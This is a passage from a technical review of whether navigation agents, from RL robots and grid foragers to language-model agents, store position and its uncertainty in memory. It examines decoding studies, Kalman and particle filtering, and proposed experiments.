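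Another explanation is that when a blind agent hits a wall, its sensor gives the collision's location in the same coordinates as the map. A depth image shows the wall's distance from the agent's current viewpoint, so the network has to rotate and shift that measurement according to the agent's position and heading to place the wall on the map. *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that classical mapping systems perform this conversion explicitly, while a network trained end to end has to learn it. A sighted agent may never need to learn the conversion if it avoids walls as it sees them.

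The agent's memory could then contain the positions of nearby walls relative to the agent, which a decoder for a map centred on the starting point might miss. In *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025) instead decoded a map centred on the agent, and recovered a sighted robot's 3-by-3-metre surroundings well.

The untrained control also sets a higher baseline when the agent has a camera, because a random network that receives depth images can retain traces of the walls it has just seen, while one that receives only coordinates has no direct measurement of any wall. The sighted agent's overlap of 40.1 percent is not comparable with the blind agent's 32.5 percent, because the two agents had different networks and were tested in different houses.

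A model with sight can still hold a layout in its memory. The world model tested by Pasukonis and colleagues received camera images, and its memory held most of the small maze's layout. But that model learned by prediction, whereas an agent rewarded for reaching a goal needs to remember walls only if they affect its route.

The task matters as well. In *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022) studied two groups of sighted agents in simulated rooms, one that had to reach given coordinates and one that had to find an object. The decoders predicted which surrounding points the agent could reach, at three distances and in every direction, and whether it had visited a location before. To give all agents the same experience, they fed them routes chosen by people, with deliberate collisions and repeated visits.

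The memories of the object-finding agents held information about reachable places and past visits. The agents with coordinates relied less on vision, and their memories held information about progress towards the target. This fits the idea that a memory holds what the task requires, since an agent searching for an object benefits from knowing where it has already looked. But many of the reachable points lie in front of the agent, where the current image may show them, so points behind the agent are a better test of memory.

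An agent with a small field of view is between blind and fully sighted. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) trained a recurrent agent on thousands of random 10 by 10 mazes in which it saw only its immediate surroundings. The paper examines whether the agent's memory represents direction, obstacles and differences between paths. It also reports an intervention that halved the agent's success rate, which is stronger evidence than decoding alone that the agent uses the information in its memory.

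None of these studies isolates the effect of sight, because they also differ in task, network or training. One could train the same network in the same houses with a depth camera whose range increases from zero to several metres. If sight makes a stored map unnecessary, then as the range grows, the memory should contain less information about walls outside the camera's view. If the problem is the change of coordinates, maps centred on the agent should remain easy to decode while maps centred on the starting point become harder to decode.

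## A real robot with noisy odometry and agents in open-ended arenas

The agents of Wijmans and colleagues read their exact coordinates from a sensor, but a robot in a real building has to estimate its position from the motion of wheels that slip and from occasional position fixes. Janny and colleagues ran 262 episodes with a physical robot to find out whether its trained policy predicts the robot's motion and what the policy's memory contains. The uncertainty in this robot's position is mostly about how far off a single estimate is, rather than which of two places the robot is in.

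### Two position signals

The set-up comes from *Learning to navigate efficiently and precisely in real environments* (Bono, Poirier and colleagues, 2024). The robot receives the goal's coordinates once, relative to its starting point, and drives there. It has a forward-facing colour camera and four depth cameras pointing in different directions, whose readings are combined into a scan of the distances to nearby obstacles. A GRU (two layers in Janny and colleagues' version) takes in the colour image, the scan, the previous action and two estimates of the robot's pose. Three times a second, the policy picks one of 28 combinations of forward and turning speed.

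The first estimate comes from odometry, which adds up the movements of the wheels. It is updated at every step, but its errors accumulate. With the noise that Bono and colleagues used in training, the estimated heading is typically off by about 10 degrees after ten seconds. If the robot then drives 10 metres in a straight line, the estimated position ends up 1.7 metres to one side of its true position.

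The second estimate comes from AMCL, a standard localiser that compares laser readings with a map made in advance. It doesn't drift, but it is coarser and arrives less often. In training, the simulator imitates it by adding Gaussian noise to the true pose, with a typical error of about 17 centimetres in each direction. A new estimate arrives every 8 to 12 steps, or roughly every three to four seconds.

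Bono and colleagues varied these inputs. In some versions the network had an extra output trained to predict the goal's current direction and distance from the robot's true pose. The table gives success rates over the same 20 routes through an office, in simulation and on the real robot.

| Position information | Extra output | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal direction from the localiser, no odometry | No | 40% | 35% |
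| Odometry and localiser | No | 70% | 50% |
| Odometry and localiser | Yes | 100% | 40% |
| Odometry only | Yes | 70% | 25% |

With 20 routes, each episode counts for 5 points, so the differences on the real robot amount to only one to five episodes. The simulated results are clearer. An agent that tracks the goal on its own does better than one that receives a noisy goal direction at each step, presumably because its memory can combine several readings. Without the localiser, the agent succeeds in six fewer of the 20 episodes.

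The extra output matters for decoding because its gradients reach the memory and directly train the network to store where the robot is relative to the goal. Ordinary decoders are designed not to affect what the network stores.

### Predicting and correcting

A Kalman filter shows what combining the two signals well would involve. It predicts the new position $\hat\mu$ from the robot's movement, then shifts this prediction part of the way towards a new reading $z$:

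$$\mu=\hat\mu+K\,(z-\hat\mu),\qquad K=\frac{P}{P+R}$$

Here $P$ is the variance of the prediction and $R$ is the variance of the reading. Suppose the robot predicts that it is 2.0 metres along a corridor, with a typical error of 10 centimetres, and the localiser gives 2.4 metres, with a typical error of 17 centimetres. Then $K$ is 0.25 and the best estimate is 2.1 metres.

A policy could also predict its movement from its own commands, before any sensor measures it. This would be useful because each command takes effect one step after the reading it is based on. At its top speed of 1 metre per second, the robot moves 33 centimetres in that time. It also has inertia, so it does not reach a commanded speed immediately.

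Janny and colleagues tested for this kind of prediction by either changing the simulated dynamics, so that the robot responded differently to the same commands, or corrupting the odometry. They matched the two disturbances in size using a measure they call "distance to belief", and compared how far success fell. If a policy takes its position straight from odometry, its success should fall mainly when the odometry is wrong, but if it predicts from its commands, its success should also fall when the dynamics change, even if the odometry is right.

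NAVER LABS Europe compared agents trained with and without realistic motion. The lab's own account, *Out of the box robot navigation and spatial AI*, concludes that training with realistic motion encourages a policy to predict its next position from its last action and then correct the prediction with its sensors.

Earlier results from Bono and colleagues show how strongly policies depend on the motion they trained with. The table gives success rates for three agents, over 2,500 simulated episodes in the first two columns and the 20 real ones in the third.

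| Training | Same motion as in training | Realistic motion | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four discrete movements, no inertia | 92.7% | 58.2% | 15% |
| 28 speed commands, no inertia | 98.0% | 0.8% | 20% |
| 28 speed commands, realistic motion | 97.4% | 97.4% | 40% |

The second agent almost always succeeded in its own simulator, but once the robot had inertia, the agent kept crashing into things and almost always failed. A likely reason is that it could no longer steer, since inertia does not by itself make odometry less accurate.

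The same problem complicates the disturbance test. Changing the dynamics can make a policy's position predictions less accurate, but it can also make a robot with an accurate position estimate overshoot a doorway. Repeating the test with an agent that receives its exact position at every step could separate the two effects. Any drop in that agent's success would come from control errors alone.

Even a policy that predicts and corrects well may not store its position uncertainty. In a Kalman filter, $P$ grows between readings and shrinks after each one. Since the noise levels in training are fixed, $P$ soon settles into a regular pattern, and a good $K$ then depends mainly on the time since the last reading. A network could learn these values of $K$ in its weights and store only that time and one position. Changing the localiser's noise during an episode, and signalling the change to the agent,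 would show whether the policy adjusts how strongly each reading corrects its position estimate.

### Where the alternative positions go

The localiser, AMCL, is a particle filter, so it can represent several hypotheses at once, such as candidate poses split between two similar rooms. Player/Stage's *amcl* driver, from which ROS's *nav2_amcl* derives, uses more particles when the pose is uncertain and fewer when it is clear. In one example, the number falls from 100,000 to under 100 as the robot localises.

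The driver has one output for a weighted sample of the hypotheses and another for only the most likely one, which users can treat as perfect odometry "at your peril". ROS's *Beluga AMCL* similarly publishes the particle cloud separately from a mean pose and its covariance. The robot's network receives a single pose.

Suppose the particle filter gives a 60 percent chance that the robot is at door A and a 40 percent chance that it is at door B. If the filter outputs only the most likely pose, the network receives "door A", just as it would if the chances were 99 percent and 1 percent. The robot then sees something that is four times as likely to be seen at door B. The probability of door B should rise to 73 percent in the first case but only to 4 percent in the second. The network cannot distinguish these cases using only the reported pose.

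The mean and covariance would indicate to the network that the estimate is poor, but they would not distinguish separate peaks at the two doors from one broad peak. The simplest particle summary of Gupta and colleagues has the same limitation.

In principle, the network could work out the alternatives from the camera and the scan, but its training does little to reward this. Both position signals are relative to a known start, and the simulated localiser's errors always form one peak around the true position. A 6-metre jump to a look-alike door would be about 35 times the typical error. The correct belief in training therefore normally has a single peak, and storing a single estimate does little harm to performance. The results don't show how the same network would handle several hypotheses if its task required them.

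This limit matters more because, according to NAVER LABS Europe, the agent ignored the colour camera and relied on the laser scan. When the lab forced it to use the camera, it still did well in simulation but failed completely on the real robot, because real images differ too much from simulated ones. Two corridors that differ only in their posters look identical in a scan but are easy to tell apart in a photograph. The localiser also uses laser distances, so it can be ambiguous in the same places. An ideal test would put the robot in two such corridors, withhold the localiser's single position estimate, and decode a probability for each corridor from the agent's memory.

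Some newer designs build prediction and correction into the agent. *Mitigating Error Accumulation in Continuous Navigation via Memory-Augmented Kalman Filtering* (2026) predicts the next state with a GRU and corrects it using stored memories. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) replaces the usual unlabelled memory with two statistics, one for the central estimate and one for its uncertainty. This gives the policy explicit access to uncertainty, which a plain GRU does not guarantee. But these statistics may have the same limit as a mean and covariance, which cannot represent several separate location hypotheses.

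The drone agent in *Acting from Belief, Looking When Needed* keeps more alternatives, but they concern the layout around the drone, not its position. It divides its surroundings into patches and stores a probability for each of several possible shapes in each patch. It treats the patches as independent, so it can't represent which shapes occur together. If a doorway spans two patches and is equally likely to be fully open or fully blocked, the stored probabilities imply a 50 percent chance that it is half open.

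The drone's planner also lacks the alternatives, because it receives only the most likely shape for each patch. But a second network takes the full belief as input and predicts where the resulting map is accurate enough to fly through. The drone uses these predictions to avoid doubtful areas and to decide when to take another depth image. It succeeded in 98 and 97 percent of flights in two kinds of simulated scene, and in a typical successful flight it needed a new image at only about 1 percent of steps. Uncertainty can therefore affect an agent's actions even when its planner uses a single hypothesis, as long as another part of the system uses the alternatives.

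### Maps, exploration and short plans

Janny and colleagues applied two decoders to the robot's memory. One produced an occupancy map of the surrounding 3 by 3 metres, and the other predicted the robot's poses up to 20 steps, or about seven seconds, ahead. They report no control with an untrained memory for either decoder.

The control matters for the map because the scan already measures the distances to nearby obstacles, and even an untrained network can retain some of its latest input, as the one given depth images did in Wijmans and colleagues' experiments. The best evidence of memory would be decoding walls that the scan cannot currently detect, such as those behind a corner the robot has just turned.

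The predictions of future poses are consistent with the memory containing a short plan, and Janny and colleagues describe the plans they found as somewhat precise over a limited horizon. However, the robot receives its current position as an input, and extending its present speed and direction would already predict the next second fairly well. A decoder that reads only the latest inputs would be a suitable baseline, especially just before a turn that the robot cannot yet see.

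These decoders also output one pose for each future moment, so if the robot might pass a table on either side, the predicted path could run through the middle of it. Even a decoder that showed both routes would reveal uncertainty about the robot's future path, not its present position.

The evidence that the memory holds information about explored areas comes from an experiment in which Janny and colleagues set the memory to zero and measured the effect on success. This tests more directly than decoding whether the agent uses its memory, but it erases everything in the memory at once, including information about the robot's recent movement and any plan.

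Bono and colleagues found that erasing memory can even help. Their robot tended to give up on a doorway after getting stuck once and look for another route, perhaps because it had stored that the way was blocked. They therefore reset the memory every ten seconds in all their real-world tests, and the robot abandoned passages less often. The robot could do without its stored position estimate because the odometry supplied a new one at the next step and the localiser supplied another soon after. With these resets, the memory never had to hold a position for longer than ten seconds.

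The policy's estimate of future reward evidently reflects its plans beyond the next movement. In one episode that NAVER LABS Europe describes, people blocked a doorway and the robot tried another route. The estimate fell below zero when that route also failed, then jumped when the robot turned back towards the first area, where it eventually got through a different door. But the estimate is a single number, and it could fall because a route is longer, because the route may be blocked or because the robot is unsure where it is.

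### Position in a foraging arena

The robot's episodes are short trips to a known goal. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, instead trained agents to survive as long as possible in ForageWorld, a 96-by-96 grid with a new layout in every episode. The agent has to find cows to eat and lakes to drink from, sleep when tired and avoid predators. It earns reward for keeping its health, food, water and energy above half their maximum.

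Each agent sees the 9 by 11 cells around it, about 1 percent of the arena, and has a GRU with 512 units as its memory. Agents first explored in widening loops around their starting point, then returned to places where they had found food. Agents without a recurrent memory got stuck in small loops and died much sooner.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a linear decoder to the memory, using the first 75 percent of each episode for training and the rest for testing. The decoder predicted the agent's position relative to the start better than chance up to 50 to 100 steps into the past or future. One decoder worked across many arenas, so it did not depend on a particular layout. Predictions of past or future positions relative to the agent's current position were no better than chance.

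Together, these two results weaken the claim about memory and planning. Suppose an agent is 30 cells east of the start and will stay within 10 cells of that position for the next 50 steps. A decoder that outputs the agent's current position will be at most 10 cells off at each step. It will appear to predict the future even though the memory holds no plan.

If the relative target is the future position minus the current one, a linear decoder that can recover both positions accurately can also recover their difference. If it fails to recover the difference, that suggests it mostly found the current position. But the paper also describes the relative target as a distance, and as coordinates that depend on which way the agent faces. A linear decoder can fail to recover either of these even if the memory holds both positions. Comparing the original predictions with ones made from the current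 position alone would show how much the memory adds.

The position code depended on an extra training objective as well as reward. The network had an additional output for estimating the agent's position relative to the start, and the squared error of this estimate helped train the memory, much like the goal output in Bono and colleagues' robot. When Simmons-Edler and colleagues removed this objective, decoding fell to chance. The agents' movement patterns changed little, but they performed worse in large arenas. So the decoding result mainly shows that a GRU can be trained to track its position, and that this helps when the arena is large.

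An agent can track its position without ever weighing two possible locations. Every episode begins at the centre of the arena, and the grid always has the same orientation. If the agent's moves are exact, it can find its position by adding them up, leaving out those that an obstacle blocked. It can then tell two identical patches of grass apart by the moves it took to reach them. The correct belief about position would therefore have a single peak throughout the episode, however little of the arena the agent can see.

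An agent that lost count could become uncertain about its position, but this decoder would not show that uncertainty because it outputs a single pair of coordinates. Starting the agent at one of two unmarked points would create the ambiguity that the present task lacks, and decoding a probability for each cell could show whether the agent's memory represents both locations.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues analyse a variable called "Uncertainty", but it measures how wrong the agent's reported position was during earlier visits to a patch of food. Across 7,978 choices by five agents, the agents were somewhat more likely to return to patches where this error had been larger. How recently the agent had visited the patch and how many cows it had seen there had much larger effects.

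An agent's error doesn't necessarily reflect its uncertainty. If the agent is 10 cells east of the start and reports 5, the error is 5 cells whether it was certain of that position or was averaging two possible ones. The preference could also have another cause, such as larger errors at patches far from the start.

The agents' periodic returns to their starting point are a more promising sign. Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest that these returns may help the agents reorient. If so, an agent should be more likely to return as its uncertainty grows, and its position error should fall once it sees the starting area.

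## Language-model agents in grid worlds

At every step, the agent that Okcu and colleagues studied receives a drawing of the whole grid with its own position marked, so it doesn't need to track its position by its moves, as the foraging agents of Simmons-Edler and colleagues did. The correct belief therefore puts all the probability on one place. Decoders applied to the agent's activations still spread their probability over several places, which shows that decoded uncertainty can arise even when the agent's input fully determines its position.

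### Decoding a fully visible grid

The agent is gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight language model. It moves through a 9 by 9 text grid, where it must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The layout never changes and moves are deterministic. At each step the model receives the current grid with labelled coordinates and whether it has the key, but no record of earlier steps. It writes out its reasoning, then picks one of four directions. The data contain 3,194 decisions from 200 trajectories.

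A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At every layer, each token has its own list of numbers, called activations, which can depend on those of all earlier tokens. The model has no separate memory like that of an LSTM. Okcu and colleagues decoded from the activations of the last three tokens of the prompt, before the model starts reasoning, and from those of the last three tokens of the reasoning, just before it outputs a move. Each token has 2,880 activations, so each decoder has 8,640 inputs.

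One decoder, a small nonlinear network, outputs the probability that the agent is in each of the 39 walkable cells. A linear decoder outputs the probability that the agent has the key, and another outputs the probability that the door is open. Position, key and door allow 39 × 2 × 2 = 156 combinations, of which 142 can occur. For example, the agent cannot stand on the key's cell without having the key, because it picks the key up on entering. Okcu and colleagues get a belief over the 142 possible states by multiplying the three probabilities for each combination, dropping the impossible combinations and rescaling the rest to add up to one.

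Multiplying the probabilities treats the three facts as independent, which can overstate the uncertainty. Suppose the activations left two equally likely possibilities, that the agent is in one cell without the key or in another cell with it. The product would assign a probability of 1/4 to each of the four combinations of cell and key, so the entropy would be 2 bits instead of 1.

The decoders trained on 80 percent of the states. The table shows how they did on the rest.

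| Decoded from held-out states | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Exact cell | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Within one step of the true cell | 95.5% | 60.8% |
| Within two steps | 99.0% | 83.5% |
| Has the key | 100.0% | 89.5% |
| Door is open | 100.0% | 88.6% |

Guessing a cell at random would be right 2.6 percent of the time.

### Where the spread comes from

Over all decisions, the entropy of the decoded belief averaged 1.49 before reasoning and 2.09 after. If the unit is bits, these values correspond to 2.8 and 4.2 equally likely states. The correct entropy is zero in both cases, so the decoded uncertainty must come from the decoder's own error, from information missing in the activations, or from the model misreading the grid.

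Decoder error evidently accounts for much of the decoded entropy. The averages of 1.49 before reasoning and 2.09 after it include states that the decoders had trained on. For the 762 decisions in held-out states, the averages were 2.79 and 3.02, so the other 2,432 decisions averaged about 1.09 and 1.79. Before reasoning, the decoded entropy was therefore 1.7 higher in held-out states than in training states, although the grid was equally visible in both. That difference is nearly three times the overall rise after reasoning.

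The training data were also very limited. The layout is fixed and the prompt contains no history, so the prompt and the activations before reasoning are identical every time the agent is in the same state. The position decoder therefore had at most about 114 distinct examples from which to learn to use 8,640 numbers, and it could nearly memorise them. All three decoders were right, both before and after reasoning, on 2,465 decisions. At most about 100 of these can involve held-out states, so the decoders were right on at least 97 percent of the decisions in their training states.

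The decoder may have been unable to get some held-out cells right. If the agent visited a cell with only one combination of key and door, and that state was held out, the cell's label never appeared in training. The decoder could then at best predict a neighbouring cell, which fits the large gap between 34.8 percent accuracy for the exact cell and 95.5 percent within one step.

A decoder can also create blur if its training repeats rare examples. In an earlier study of the same model, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder to label each cell of a fully visible grid as agent, goal, wall, open or padding. The decoder typically labelled several neighbouring cells as the agent, although only one cell per grid contains it. Because agent cells were rare, the training procedure repeated them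 until every label was equally common. If open cells outnumber agent cells by 100 to 1, this repetition turns a 2 percent chance that a cell contains the agent into a decoded probability of about 67 percent.

Arghal and colleagues also checked the agent's moves against the several most likely decoded positions, not just the top one. More moves then counted as optimal, which they interpret as planning under a distribution over plausible states. However, adding positions makes any move, even a random one, more likely to count as optimal. A fair comparison would check the moves against the same number of cells chosen at random near the true position.

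Information missing from the decoded tokens may still be available to the model. Later tokens can draw directly on the tokens that describe the grid, so the last three tokens need not encode the agent's position. They may encode the next move instead. In the study by Arghal and colleagues, a decoder predicted the next move correctly 41.5 percent of the time before the model's reasoning and 66.5 percent after it, while the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75 to 60 percent.

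In a preliminary experiment, they also replaced activations with those from a grid with the agent or the goal in a different place. This changed the model's choice of move only when they edited all layers at once, at either the grid tokens or the token just before the move. Editing one layer at the end-of-prompt tokens, from which they had decoded the map, had no effect. The model apparently does not depend on the copy of its position that the decoder reads.

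### Reported and decoded beliefs

Okcu and colleagues checked whether the model had misread the grid by asking it, for example, whether the cell to its left was a wall. It answered correctly for all 60 combinations of 15 states and four directions. Decoders applied to the original activations were right 85 percent of the time before reasoning and 88 percent after. The sample is small, but wall decoding did not get worse after reasoning, as position decoding did. This would be expected if the model keeps the information it needs for the next move.

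Single answers can be unreliable too. On 33 states chosen for studying failures, the model's first answer about whether the key was in an adjacent cell was right 67.4 percent of the time, while the most common of ten answers was right 97.0 percent.

The model's answers to questions asked during its reasoning give some evidence of real confusion. Okcu and colleagues repeatedly asked it about the four neighbouring cells, the key and the door. It answered about 83 percent correctly, although all six facts were in the prompt. Once its preferred move stopped changing, the average entropy of its answers fell from 0.39 to 0.34 bits, while accuracy barely changed. The reported uncertainty therefore fell slightly during reasoning while the decoded uncertainty rose, but the two measure different things because the reports leave out the agent's coordinates.

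A report may also include information that the model did not use to choose its move. The model answers a question in a separate run, where it can look at the grid again with that question in mind. In three cases where the agent walked into a wall, the model correctly reported that the way was blocked, but it may have checked this only when asked.

### The belief-action gap

Okcu and colleagues wanted to separate bad moves that follow from a wrong belief from moves that are bad even given the belief. They first estimated how much the agent values each state, using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers values from choices. The belief-action gap is then the value the agent gives up by not making the best move under its decoded belief:

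$$R=\max_{a'}\sum_s q(s)\,g(T(s,a'))-\sum_s q(s)\,g(T(s,a))$$

Here $q(s)$ is the decoded probability of state $s$, $a$ is the move the agent made, $T(s,a)$ is the state it leads to, and $g$ is the estimated value of a state.

Suppose the decoder gives probability 0.7 to place X and 0.3 to place Y:

| | Decoded probability | Value after moving up | Value after moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place X | 0.7 | 4 | 1 |
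| Place Y | 0.3 | 0 | 5 |
| Expected value | | 2.8 | 2.2 |

If the agent moves right, the gap is 0.6. An agent that learned its true location before choosing would expect 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.3, so the value of perfect information is 4.3 − 2.8 = 1.5.

If the grid shows the agent at Y, moving right was the best move and the agent had nothing left to learn about its position. In that case, the gap of 0.6 and the information value of 1.5 both come from the decoder putting most of its probability on the wrong location.

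Across all decisions, the gap was 0.467 when the model had to move without reasoning and 0.268 after it reasoned. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make moves more consistent with the decoded belief without making that belief more precise.

| Decisions | Entropy before | Entropy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All decoders right | 1.11 | 1.81 | 0.514 | 0.288 |
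| All | 1.49 | 2.09 | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Held-out states | 2.79 | 3.02 | 0.316 | 0.199 |

In each gap column, the gap shrinks as the decoded entropy grows. One reason could be that a more uncertain belief averages over more places, which makes the expected values of the four moves more similar, so a bad choice loses less. The rise in entropy after reasoning may therefore explain part of the fall in the gap. The table is not enough to determine whether it does, because the groups contain different states. Recomputing the gap with the agent's true state instead of the decoded belief would settle the question.

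The estimated values also changed. Okcu and colleagues fitted them separately for the two conditions, and the values predicted 29.2 percent of the agent's moves in held-out states before reasoning and 45.2 percent after. Values that predict moves better tend to make those moves look more consistent. However, the gap still fell under different settings for how strictly the model of the agent follows the values.

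### Editing activations and editing text

To find out what determines the model's move, Okcu and colleagues edited the activations of up to 12 tokens at the end of its reasoning. A decoder could predict fairly well from these tokens' activations how strongly the model favored one of the four moves. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6 percent of cases, no more often than adding a random direction of the same size. Replacing all of these tokens' activations at one layer with those from another decision produced the other decision's move in 20.8 percent of cases.

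Changing the text worked much better. The researchers added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. The model switched every time if it had given its first choice a probability below 70 percent, and 62.5 percent of the time even if that probability was 95 percent or more. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6 percent of cases.

The edits to activations left the grid and most of the reasoning intact, so the model could still get the same information from them. The edits also targeted the choice of move rather than the agent's position. Unlike the changes Ehrlich and colleagues made to hidden states in their transformers, none of these edits inserted a different belief about location, so they do not show whether the agent would act on one.

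### Grids that are only partly visible

Arghal and colleagues originally planned to hide part of the grid. The agent would have seen cells within a radius of three, with walls blocking its view, and received its full history. They dropped the idea because gpt-oss-20b walked into walls, backtracked needlessly and headed for known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a leading model at the time, also backtracked and revisited dead ends. The written reasoning was mostly about the next step and rarely about past moves.

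Some models navigate well when a program maintains the map for them. Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte (2026), in *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability*, tested nine models on 19 by 21 grids. Each move revealed a 5 by 5 window, which the simulator added to a map that the model received at the next step. The models received only the current and previous maps, because longer histories had caused looping. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b reached the goal in every run on all three layouts, though usually not by the shortest path. On the hardest layout, GPT-5 took 32 steps when 24 would have been enough. Several other models got stuck in loops and did worse than random moves.

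Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, applied a linear decoder to a language model's activations to label each cell of a partly visible 5 by 5 grid as free, blocked or unknown. The decoder got every cell right in 72 to 80 percent of cases. But the prompt already listed the known free and blocked cells, so the decoder mostly recovered what the model had just read. The label "unknown" also gives no probability that the cell is blocked, so it is not a belief.

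Luo and colleagues found a similar mismatch between the information in the models and their actions. Another decoder ranked the four moves by the remaining distance to the goal. In 34 to 58 percent of situations, depending on the model, it identified the best move while the model chose a worse one. Editing the activations did have some effect here. They learned how activations naturally change when a cell switches from free to blocked, and used those changes to steer the model towards better moves. The success rate of the weakest model rose from 14 to 30 percent, and the other two improved by 6 and 9 points. In this grid, the controller also replaced moves into known obstacles, which may account for part of the gain.

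In all these experiments the agent always knows where it is, so the uncertainty concerns only the layout.

### Mazes that hide the agent's position

*AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (Potapov, 2026) describes text mazes in which an agent can lose track of its position. The agent is given its starting cell and the size of the maze, but never a map. A river carries the agent downstream without revealing the direction, and a pit moves it to another pit.

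If a straight river carries an agent two cells from the centre of a 5 by 5 maze in an unknown direction, the agent could be in the middle of any of the four sides, so the correct belief has four peaks. If it then tries to move right and hits the outer border, it must be on the right-hand side. If it moves freely, the other three possibilities remain.

The table shows success rates with a generous limit on steps. The models received the full history of moves and observations.

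| Maze | Random moves | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3, no rivers or pits (two sets) | 17–24% | 49–65% | 71–79% |
| 3×3 with rivers | 22% | 53% | 51% |
| 3×3 with pits | 25% | 36% | 42% |
| 5×4 with both | 3% | 3% | 1% |

Both models succeeded less often in mazes with pits. Random moves did about as well as before, so these mazes were probably not harder to escape by luck. In a few runs on the largest mazes, GPT-5.5 succeeded about 30 percent of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about 40 percent. When the models wrote notes before each move, these rates rose to 60 and 70 percent.

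Potapov takes this as a sign that models that only read the history do not internally build the information they would put in notes. However, Potapov did not decode any activations, and the success rates alone cannot establish this. Writing notes also gives a model more steps of computation, and a model may hold information that it fails to use, as the decoding results of Luo and colleagues suggest.

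### Asking a model for its map

Researchers cannot decode the internal states of models with closed weights, but they can prompt the models to report their beliefs. In *Theory of Space*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models explore three connected rooms containing 12 objects and prompted them for a map with coordinates after every step. They inferred each model's estimate of its own position from the map. In a text version of the rooms, GPT-5.2 scored 86.7 percent for its own position and Gemini 3 Pro scored 85.2 percent. With camera images, the scores fell to 64.7 and 73.9 percent. Models often placed an object correctly at first, then misplaced it on later maps.

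These maps allow only one position per object, so they cannot express two hypotheses. The text version would suit a test of multiple hypotheses well, because descriptions like "front-left and near" often fit several cells. Zhang and colleagues already compute which cells remain possible for each object to measure how efficiently the models explore. They could ask the models to list those cells and compare the answers with the computed sets. Their existing uncertainty test asks a model to pick out unobserved points from a set of candidates, which tests whether it knows where it has looked rather than where it might be.

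In *Thinking on Maps*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models explore street maps from 15 cities before answering questions. How the agent recorded its experience affected the answers more than how it explored, and sequence or graph records helped most with planning routes. Good answers in this set-up depend on the stored record as well as on the model.

Some agents keep their beliefs outside the language model, so those beliefs are not evidence about the model's activations. The object-searching agent in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* is one example. Similarly, *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) tracks the entropy and accuracy of a planner's explicit belief in partly visible grids.

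### The missing maze experiment

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to decode several location hypotheses from a language or vision-language model in an ambiguous maze. In the closest work, *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, six open-weight models read strings of letters generated by random processes with hidden states. Decoders were trained to predict the correct belief about the hidden state, not the true state, and explained 83 to 99 percent of the belief's variance, depending on the model and the process. Replacing the encoded belief with an unrelated one made the models' predictions much worse, while edits that kept a suitable belief did little harm.

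A random walk through a maze is also a hidden Markov process, where the hidden state is the agent's cell and each observation is a letter for what the agent sees there. If corridors look the same, like the identical hallways of Guo and colleagues, a model could predict the next observation inside a corridor without knowing which corridor it is in. A decoder that still recovered each corridor's probability would have found information the model doesn't need for its next prediction.

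The models needed 5,000 to 10,000 letters before their predictions settled, because they first had to learn the process. Putting a map of the maze in the prompt could reduce that number. One could then run the tests suggested for those hallways, which involve using an unreliable cue and editing the decoded weights.
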